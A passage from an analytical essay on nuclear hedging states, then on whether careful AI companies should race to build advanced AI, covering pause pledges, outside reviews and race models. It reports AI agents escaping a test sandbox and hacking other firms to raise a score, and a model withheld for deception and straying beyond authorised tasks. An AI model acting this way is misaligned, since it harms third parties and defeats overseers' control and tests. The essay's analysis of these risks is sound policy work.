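Pakistan is the obvious place to look for harm done by India's ostensibly restrained programme. But Pakistan decided to seek a bomb before India's 1974 test, which is usually said to have prompted it. In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. A few weeks later its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered his scientists in Multan and asked them for a bomb. Narang likewise describes Pakistan as hedging until 1971 and actively seeking a weapon from 1972.

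The Indian test therefore cannot have caused the decision. Defeat by a stronger conventional army was reason enough. In Narang's scheme, a state with such a neighbour faces an acute threat even if the neighbour has no nuclear weapons.

India's preparations may still have contributed. Bhutto had been thinking about an Indian bomb since at least 1965, when he said that if India built one, Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get their own. By 1972 India had a reactor and a reprocessing plant that no inspector visited, and it had refused to sign the NPT. Pakistani planners could not safely assume that India would hold back, whatever its diplomats promised. Pakistan's case is the best support so far for the claim that governments react to preparations as well as to finished weapons, though it is hard to say how much the preparations added to the shock of 1971.

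The effects of the test itself are clearer. It made the Pakistani programme more urgent and prompted A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, to offer Bhutto his services that year. Khan later brought home designs for uranium centrifuges. But the test also alarmed the exporting countries. Robichaud describes in Asterisk how they agreed in 1974 on a list of items they would sell only under inspection, and then formed the group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership of the NPT rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975. France, under American pressure, later withdrew from a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant.

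The controls did not stop Pakistan, partly because the United States tolerated its programme. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and put that ahead of non-proliferation, as Shaw (2022) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book. India twice considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. By about 1990 Pakistan could build a weapon. It held its first tests on 28 May 1998, seventeen days after India began a new round of tests.

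In May 2025, Pakistan's prime minister convened the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons, during what Albertson, Amato and colleagues call the most serious military crisis between India and Pakistan in decades.

### Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. According to Miljković, the two events set off a frantic race for a Yugoslav deterrent. The fear of a Soviet attack eased after Stalin died in 1953, but by the mid-1950s Tito had another reason to want a deterrent. He expected that if West Germany and Italy acquired the bomb, both blocs would spread nuclear weapons among their members until nuclear-armed states surrounded Yugoslavia. He supported every international initiative that might prevent this, but secretly sped up his own programme in case they failed.

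Yugoslavia publicly called for complete nuclear disarmament. It had helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961 and competed with India for influence there. But it had little of the expertise that Sweden brought to the talks. At a meeting in April 1962, the foreign ministry admitted that it had nobody who could follow the technical side of the negotiations, and its diplomats did not know how many nuclear weapons existed or how to detect a test. They had evidently learned almost nothing about disarmament from the country's ten years of weapons work, perhaps because the scientists worked in secret and apart from the foreign ministry.

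Yugoslavia signed the NPT on 10 July 1968 and largely abandoned its weapons work. The foreign ministry had reasoned that without a treaty West Germany and Italy would get the bomb first, because Yugoslavia had less money and weaker technology. It thought the country would be safest if none of its potential enemies had the weapon, even if Yugoslavia had to go without it too. When ministries and institutes were asked for their views on ratification, the army replied in two sentences, asking only that Yugoslavia wait for its neighbours and West Germany before ratifying. Miljković concludes that the policy rested almost entirely on national self-interest, despite the speeches about peace.

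In this account, the Yugoslav government worried about West German, Italian and Indian bombs. The account does not list Swedish or Swiss bombs among its worries, which is further evidence that the two neutral programmes alarmed few people outside their own region.

Yugoslavia worried that an Indian bomb would secure India's leadership of the non-aligned countries, when Yugoslavia was many years from being able to build its own. Nobody in Belgrade feared an Indian attack. In 1968, Indian and Canadian assurances that India would not build a bomb helped to persuade Yugoslavia to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

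Yugoslavia broke those assurances six years later. Narang dates a second, secret Yugoslav programme to the years from 1974 to 1987. It began after India's test, and the old rivalry offers a motive, so the example of a respectable state may have encouraged another to try. The evidence is mostly timing, however, and a government paper linking the two would make it much stronger. Yugoslavia had by then ratified the NPT. The treaty had ended its first programme, but the country still had the scientists and the temptation to try again. The second programme ended without a bomb, when the country was deep in economic trouble.

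### Canada

Canada could have built an atomic bomb before almost any other country. During the war, British, Canadian and other scientists in Montreal designed heavy-water reactors as part of the Allied atomic project, and in 1947 a powerful heavy-water reactor began operating at Chalk River in Ontario. But in December 1945 the minister responsible, C. D. Howe, had told parliament that Canada did not intend to make atomic bombs, and no later government reversed that policy.

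Robichaud names Canada among the early countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, while Narang leaves it off his list of 29. Narang's choice fits Howe's statement better. Canada had the capability but did not keep the decision open, so it was an abstainer rather than a cautious participant.

Canada could also abstain comfortably because it belonged to NATO and bordered the United States. It sold uranium for American and British bombs, and from 1963 to 1984 its own forces were equipped to fire American nuclear warheads.

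Canada nevertheless contributed more to the spread of nuclear weapons than Sweden and Switzerland combined. It gave India the CIRUS reactor as development aid in the 1950s, when the United States was also sharing civilian nuclear technology around the world. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the promise let the Indian government call a nuclear explosion peaceful. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would not accept this interpretation. She went ahead, and the device India exploded in 1974 used plutonium from CIRUS. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976.

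Canadian diplomats had been too confident about India. Before Yugoslavia signed the NPT, they guaranteed that India would not make bombs with plutonium from a CANDU, the Canadian power reactor it had also bought. They also expected that India would not produce plutonium independently before 1975. Miljković reports that Belgrade accepted this. The guarantee did not cover India's older research reactor.

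India might have got a bomb without Canada, whose help mainly saved it time. It had able physicists and could have tried other suppliers or built a reactor itself, as it did in the 1980s. Even so, civilian exports from a country with no wish for nuclear weapons made a bigger difference than the Swiss or Swedish weapons programme. Their effect depended on who received the equipment and on what terms. India had given Canada the kind of promise that Canada later demanded from Switzerland, but inspections would have been more useful.

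### South Africa

South Africa began enriching uranium around 1970 and in 1971 approved work on nuclear explosives, officially for mining. Like India, it described the work as peaceful, but it did not also campaign for disarmament, and it hid its later work. Narang counts it as the only state to have succeeded with a hiding strategy, and dates its nuclear capability to 1979. South Africa went on to build six weapons.

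South Africa's planners never expected to win a war with nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Cuban troops and Soviet weapons were arriving in neighbouring Angola, and South Africa, isolated because of apartheid, could not count on Western help. Its strategy had three steps. At first, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an invasion threatened, it would secretly tell Western governments, above all the United States, about its weapons in the hope that they would intervene. If they refused, it would test a weapon underground or announce its arsenal.

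In 1989 South Africa's new president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered the nuclear weapons programme closed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government could foresee an end to white minority rule. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk didn't tell parliament about the weapons until 1993, after technicians had dismantled them.

Narang suggests that South Africa's success tempts other states to try hiding their nuclear programmes. But that success was secret until 1993, and five of the eight failed hidden programmes he lists had ended by then, so it cannot have tempted the states that ran them.

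A state's public position is not always a good guide to what it will do. South Africa's government professed little restraint, yet it gave up finished weapons once its fears had faded. India built nuclear weapons despite professing restraint for four decades.

| State | Main motive | Closest point to a bomb | Effect on others | Outcome | Most likely cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
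| Sweden | Defence against Soviet invasion | A few years away | Signature of treaties put pressure on Switzerland | Stopped, 1966–68 | Divided governing party, then public opposition and cheaper alternatives |
| Switzerland | Armed neutrality | Many years away | Brief alarm in Moscow | Stopped in practice, 1964 | Reluctant ministers, Mirage affair |
| India | China's bomb, status | Built weapons | Added to Pakistan's fears; possibly restarted Yugoslav work; led to export controls | Tested 1974 and 1998 | Nuclear-armed neighbour, no protector, eventual agreement at home |
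| Yugoslavia | Fear of Moscow, then of German and Italian bombs; later perhaps rivalry with India | Never close | Little known | Stopped around 1968, restarted 1974, ended 1987 | The NPT kept the bomb from West Germany and Italy; later, probably money |
| Canada | None for a bomb of its own | One or two years away, by a CIA estimate | Supplied India's reactor | Never tried | Early decision, safe position in an alliance |
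| South Africa | Isolation, war in Angola | Built six weapons | Little known | Dismantled them, 1989–91 | End of the threat and of apartheid |

### How many hedgers built the bomb?

Six states are too few to reveal what usually happens. Two researchers have looked at all the known cases, with different definitions.

Levite studied what he calls nuclear reversal. *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again*, CISAC's notice for a talk he gave at Stanford University, defines this as a government's decision to slow or stop an officially sanctioned nuclear weapons programme. Sweden fits the definition poorly because its parliament never sanctioned a weapons programme. Levite's idea of hedging covers such cases better, and he uses it to explain why the dozens of nuclear states that people predicted in the 1960s never appeared. His article *Never Say Never Again* gives most of the credit to the United States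 for creating a climate that encouraged restraint.

American influence partly explains Sweden's case, as the price of enriched uranium shows, but it explains Yugoslavia's less well. Miljković finds that American officials put little pressure on Yugoslavia over the NPT, and that it signed mainly because the treaty would bind West Germany.

Levite and Dalton estimate that about thirty states explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and that most of those that approached the threshold stopped short or turned back. Narang lists which strategy each of 29 states followed and in which years. He sorts the hedgers by whether they faced an acute threat, whether a great power had formally promised to protect them, and whether their politicians agreed on building weapons.

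| Type of hedger | Situation | States | Later built a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No acute threat | 7 | India, South Africa |
| Insurance | Threatened, with a formal protector | 9 | France |
| Hard | Threatened, no formal protector, no agreement at home | 10 | India, Israel, Pakistan |

Four states appear under two types, so the list contains 22 hedgers in all. Five of them, or 23 per cent, later built the bomb. Three in ten of the hard hedgers, the group that includes Sweden and Switzerland, did so.

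Eleven of the 22 states, including Sweden and Switzerland, never went beyond hedging. South Korea sought a weapon first, then fell back to hedging. The other ten moved from hedging to an active attempt to get the bomb, and five of them succeeded.

For comparison, seven states on Narang's list sought a weapon without hedging first, and five of them got one. Narang writes that ten of nineteen active pursuers succeeded, but his list has only eighteen.

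These figures are less solid than they look, for three reasons. The first is that Japan, Germany, South Korea and Iran were still hedging when Narang wrote. Without those four, five of the remaining eighteen hedgers built the bomb. The United States and Israel have since struck Iran's nuclear sites, in June 2025 and again from February 2026, according to Albertson and colleagues.

A state that did not build the bomb did not necessarily choose restraint. Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors, and a war and United Nations inspectors later ended Iraq's weapons programme. Counting Iraq alongside Sweden can help estimate how often programmes fail, but not how often caution leads a government to stop.

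The third problem is with the classification. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars were often alarmist and saw an intention to build weapons where there was little or none. If so, some of the states listed as having "stopped" never really started, and restraint looks more common than it was. Historians can also disagree about the same programme. Narang classifies Yugoslavia as hedging from 1948 to 1960, while Miljković describes the first years as a race and finds that work continued until the NPT.

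### Learning only from the states that stopped

Seventeen of the 22 states that hedged ended up without a bomb or still have none, compared with two of the seven that never hedged. These figures do not show whether hedging itself makes a state less likely to build a bomb, because states hedge when they are unsure, and unsure states are less likely to build one whatever strategy they follow. The states that never hedged included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which wanted the weapon badly and were strong enough to pursue it directly.

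Someone who studies only Sweden and Switzerland will notice that both postponed the decision, relied on a civilian reactor programme and presented themselves as peaceful, and may take these as the reasons they stopped. India did all of this too, and it went on to build nuclear weapons. To tell whether delay favours restraint, one has to know what share of the states that delayed later stopped. Counting how many of the states that stopped had delayed doesn't show this, because the count would be the same even if a hundred other states had delayed and then built weapons.

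The bias can also affect language. People readily think of Sweden as a restrained country and India as a nuclear power because they know that India later built nuclear weapons and Sweden did not. In 1965, both were democracies whose leaders argued for disarmament while their scientists kept the option open, and of the two, only India had a working reprocessing plant.

According to MIT's account of his work, Narang complains that scholars concentrate on the states that got the bomb and overlook those that were unsure whether they wanted it. Shaw points out that Narang's own list contains only states that seriously considered nuclear weapons, so it cannot be used to explain why most countries, including some with large nuclear industries, never did. This omission matters for judging whether a cautious state should have started a weapons programme, because the natural comparison is with a capable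 state that did not, such as Canada.

Seven states qualify under the rule at the start of this section: Sweden, Switzerland, India, Yugoslavia, Canada, Egypt and Japan. Of these, only India built the bomb. A slightly wider rule, which would also be reasonable, could include Israel. From the 1960s its leaders promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, though it was not non-aligned and did not campaign for disarmament. It is widely believed to have built nuclear weapons by 1967. If the promise counts as professed restraint, the figure becomes two in eight, and leaving out Canada, which never worked on a bomb of its own, makes it two in seven. With so few cases, these two choices about which states to include double the share that built the bomb.

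## The case for and against careful companies building advanced AI

A few companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, led in the United States by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each trains a model, sells access to it, and uses both the income and the model to build a better one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Researchers call the use of AI to build better AI "recursive self-improvement". In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That month Anthropic raised more than 81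 billion dollars in the largest initial public offering ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

The same companies warn that people could lose control of these systems or use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Competition adds to the danger if companies keep up by cutting safety work such as alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Yet some of these companies give safety as a main reason for competing.

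### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI was the first prominent safety-focused AI developer to make this argument for competing. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would otherwise dominate the field. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any other careful project that came close to building AI as capable as people at most valuable work.

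Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped to develop two of its early language models, according to his hosts in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff made a similar argument when they founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Musk later founded xAI, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence. Critics can point to this history as evidence that a careful entrant trains its own competitors. Some of these people would probably have built advanced AI anyway, since Amodei had come to OpenAI from Google's AI laboratory. But OpenAI brought them together and gave them experience of building large models, and they added three companies to a race that its founders had hoped to make safer.

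The argument as Amodei now makes it has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful company builds it.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it, so careful ones should be at the front.
3. A company at the front can do better safety research, influence the rules and set an example that rivals have commercial reasons to follow.
4. The company stays careful under competition, and the good it does outweighs the speed it adds to the race.

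If all four claims are true, the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, the conclusion Amodei (2026) reaches in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He defends the first three at length. On the fourth, he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and answers with the company's track record.

### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He thinks a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because its benefits in medicine and elsewhere are so large.

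Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that one company cannot stop the race, but argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology for that reason has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation.

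The premise that others will build powerful AI anyway is more convincing about whether the technology arrives than about when. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, but possibly more slowly, with one less competitor to keep up with. The premise is also somewhat circular when several companies rely on it, because each can correctly observe that the others will go ahead, while its own work gives them the same reason to continue. Amodei evidently thinks companies and governments can change the pace, since he has recently proposed ways to slow down.

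### Does a careful company at the front make AI safer?

Some evidence suggests that developers differ in how carefully they build. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to get a better score on a test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, credits the company with models that are plainly better aligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's. But Amodei warns against treating the July break-in as one company's failure, since similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

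The main objection is that a careful company makes its competitors hurry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, leads others to race. He would accept this if Anthropic's safety practices were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic does not need to be first, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

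Supporters disagree about why careful companies should be at the front, and one version of their argument requires a lead over rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option of having careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible, then use the lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same plan as a nationalist's call to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore go faster. CA23 objects, more practically, that Anthropic looks unlikely to have even a month's lead.

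Amodei's version, which he calls a "Race to the Top", does not need a long lead. Anthropic is supposed to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that competitors adopt them. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Buterin's and CA23's objections are much weaker against this version, but it depends heavily on rivals copying Anthropic's practices. Nobody can observe the same race without Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much the company speeds it up.

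### What a place at the front allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models a gold mine. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the most capable models, but a weaker reason for them to build those models, since a company could give outsiders access.

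The research may also be less reliable than it looks. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to know whether training has made the models safer or only better at passing the tests.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits such company frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's example works, although the British government was also pressing companies for such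 policies at the time, and writing a framework costs a company much less than delaying a product.

Critics worry about what a company does with such influence. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. The company seems to have real influence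 on legislation, but it does not always use it to favour stricter rules.

**An example to rivals.** Amodei's evidence for the Race to the Top is mostly about hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He names no practice or company, so readers can't check the claim. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

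Critics see a drawback in the same success at hiring. Anthropic has attracted thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of its reputation for responsibility. Some might not otherwise have worked for a company building advanced AI, and their presence makes the work look more respectable. Defenders can reply that people who care about safety do more good inside such a company than outside it. That depends on how much the company listens to them when caution would cost it money.

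### The record in 2026

AI companies and their critics took many actions in 2026 that bear on the argument, but few show that one company's conduct changed another's.

| When | Event | Effect on another company |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause even if rivals do not | Rivals' progress loosened Anthropic's promise |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic refuses the US military's terms | Staff at OpenAI and Google asked for the same limits; the companies reportedly sought the contract |
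| July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into other companies' systems | Amodei gives this as a reason for Anthropic to slow down |
| July | Employees of AI companies sign *Pacing the Frontier* | None shown; the signers said what they wanted |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None shown; OpenAI gave its own tests as the reason |
| October | METR publishes a review of Anthropic's risk report | None shown; it is an outside opinion of Anthropic |
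| November | More than 1,000 people call Anthropic unsafe | None shown; it is the signers' opinion |
| November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period | Too recent to tell |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company's refusal can impress its rivals' employees and also create an opportunity for those rivals. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Meanwhile, the two companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

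### The promise Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

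People still disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quotes an early explanation of such commitments, which included delaying development "if needed" and made no exception if rivals did not delay. But the same explanation included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry.

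Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, since a company that stops while its competitors carry on could lose its influence and protect nobody. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave it up before ever having to pause under it. In the clearest case in the record of one company's behaviour affecting another's, the less restrained companies influenced the careful one. This counts directly against the premise that a careful company stays careful under competition.

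The new policy did add something. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports, and the policy sets out how outsiders should review them.

### Outside checks on Anthropic

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In METR's October review of that section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

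That is weak evidence that a careful builder makes powerful AI safe. If the models were safe mostly because their capabilities were limited, they will become less safe as Anthropic makes them more capable, unless its safeguards improve faster.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. For METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

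Commercial secrecy therefore limits how much outsiders can learn, even when the company cooperates. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. The October review is some evidence against this view, since Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it and did neither, although the conclusions were unflattering. The review shows that a company can let outsiders criticise its safety case in public, which is the kind of practice the Race to the Top is supposed to spread.

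### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI has also slowed down at times. Altman said that the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

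Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that Anthropic's standards are spreading, though supporters of the Race to the Top might interpret the decision that way. OpenAI had also just had an alarming accident of its own. The episode does show that a leading company can withhold a finished product for safety reasons without waiting for its competitors. However, OpenAI had a replacement within about two months, so it gave up much less than Anthropic would have under the pause it had once promised.

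### The calls for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The letter had over 1,200 signers the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

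OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that the world would need to pace the rate of AI advancement "at some point in the future", which did not commit OpenAI to doing anything now. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower race but each loses by slowing down alone.

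Amodei went further in a September essay that proposed three steps. Companies should give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies should agree on limits, and the United States should seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman and Musk responded favourably, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Karpf replied that Amodei should not be the person deciding the pace, since his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

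In Part 2, published at the end of November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to control the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

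Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic took these steps at some sacrifice, but the gap between 14 days and the 60 it proposed shows how much of its own proposal it was willing to carry out before its rivals had to do the same.

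In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the voluntary wait with Amodei's proposed law. Suppose that six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. Waiting fourteen days each time would then add 84 days in total, while the law would add between 360 and 540. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. By that standard, the law might be enough, but the voluntary wait is far too short. Amodei calls it a first small step and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

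### Should a careful company stop alone?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers include Nobel laureates, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. They share a distrust of Anthropic but may not agree on what it should do instead.

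Some critics propose what they call SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". They think the company, or the individual employee, should stop building dangerous AI and tell the public why. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that this is the obvious course for anyone building something that might kill everyone, and that those who continue bear the burden of proof. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes putting most of the effort into persuading careful companies to stop alone, because less careful ones would then be ahead.

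Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who also signed the statement, proposes a middle course in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One leading company would stop research on making its models more capable, define the pause in its own terms, and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume the research if the others did not follow. He thinks this could be easier than getting several companies to promise to pause if the rest do, because such promises require them to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

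Irving's plan addresses Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, since a company that can resume does not give up its place permanently. The company could still lose customers, investors and part of its lead while paused. A trial would also produce evidence the Race to the Top has so far lacked, because everyone could see whether any rival stopped too.

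## What models and experiments say about a careful competitor

Irving's trial pause is so far only a proposal. Researchers have instead built simplified races, some as mathematical models and some as games that people play for money.

In a race model, two or more players choose how much effort to put into speed and how much into safety. Speed improves a player's chance of finishing first and winning a prize, such as profit or military power. It also raises the chance of a disaster, which in most models hurts every player, including the careful ones. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A player that hurries gets the whole benefit of its better chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger, so all the players may go faster than any of them would like.

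### A worked example

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a careless developer is building a dangerous technology alone, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. A careful developer, whose own risk would be 10 per cent, then enters and has an even chance of finishing first. If only the winner's system can cause the disaster, the average risk falls to 15 per cent.

Competition may also make both developers hurry. If this raises each one's risk by more than a third, the average rises from 15 per cent to above 20 per cent, and entry no longer helps.

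The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Risk after entry if nobody hurries | Entry stops helping once k passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.33 |
| The careful entrant wins only a quarter of the time | 17.5% | 1.14 |
| The entrant becomes less careful, and its own risk rises to 16% | 18% | 1.11 |
| Either developer can cause a disaster, whoever finishes first | 28% | 0.70 |

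In the last row, the careful developer adds a second source of danger without replacing the first. Its entry then helps only if it makes both developers about 30 per cent safer. Supporters of the Race to the Top think something like this can happen because rivals copy good practices, so k could be below 1.

### What would fix k

Estimating k requires knowing how much existing developers speed up when another joins, and how much each month they save adds to the danger. It also matters whether a small lead is enough to win, and whether rivals adopt the entrant's safety practices.

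*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the first two. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of computing power that each company spends on making its models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The result therefore shows how much competition could matter if that scenario were right, but it isn't evidence for the scenario.

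In this model, adding competitors makes each company race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each company instead adds its own danger, the companies may slow down a little as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

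These results suggest that an extra competitor does harm, but they don't cover a competitor that is more careful than its rivals. The companies in Gan's model are all alike and spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety, so adding one increases competition without making the average company more careful.

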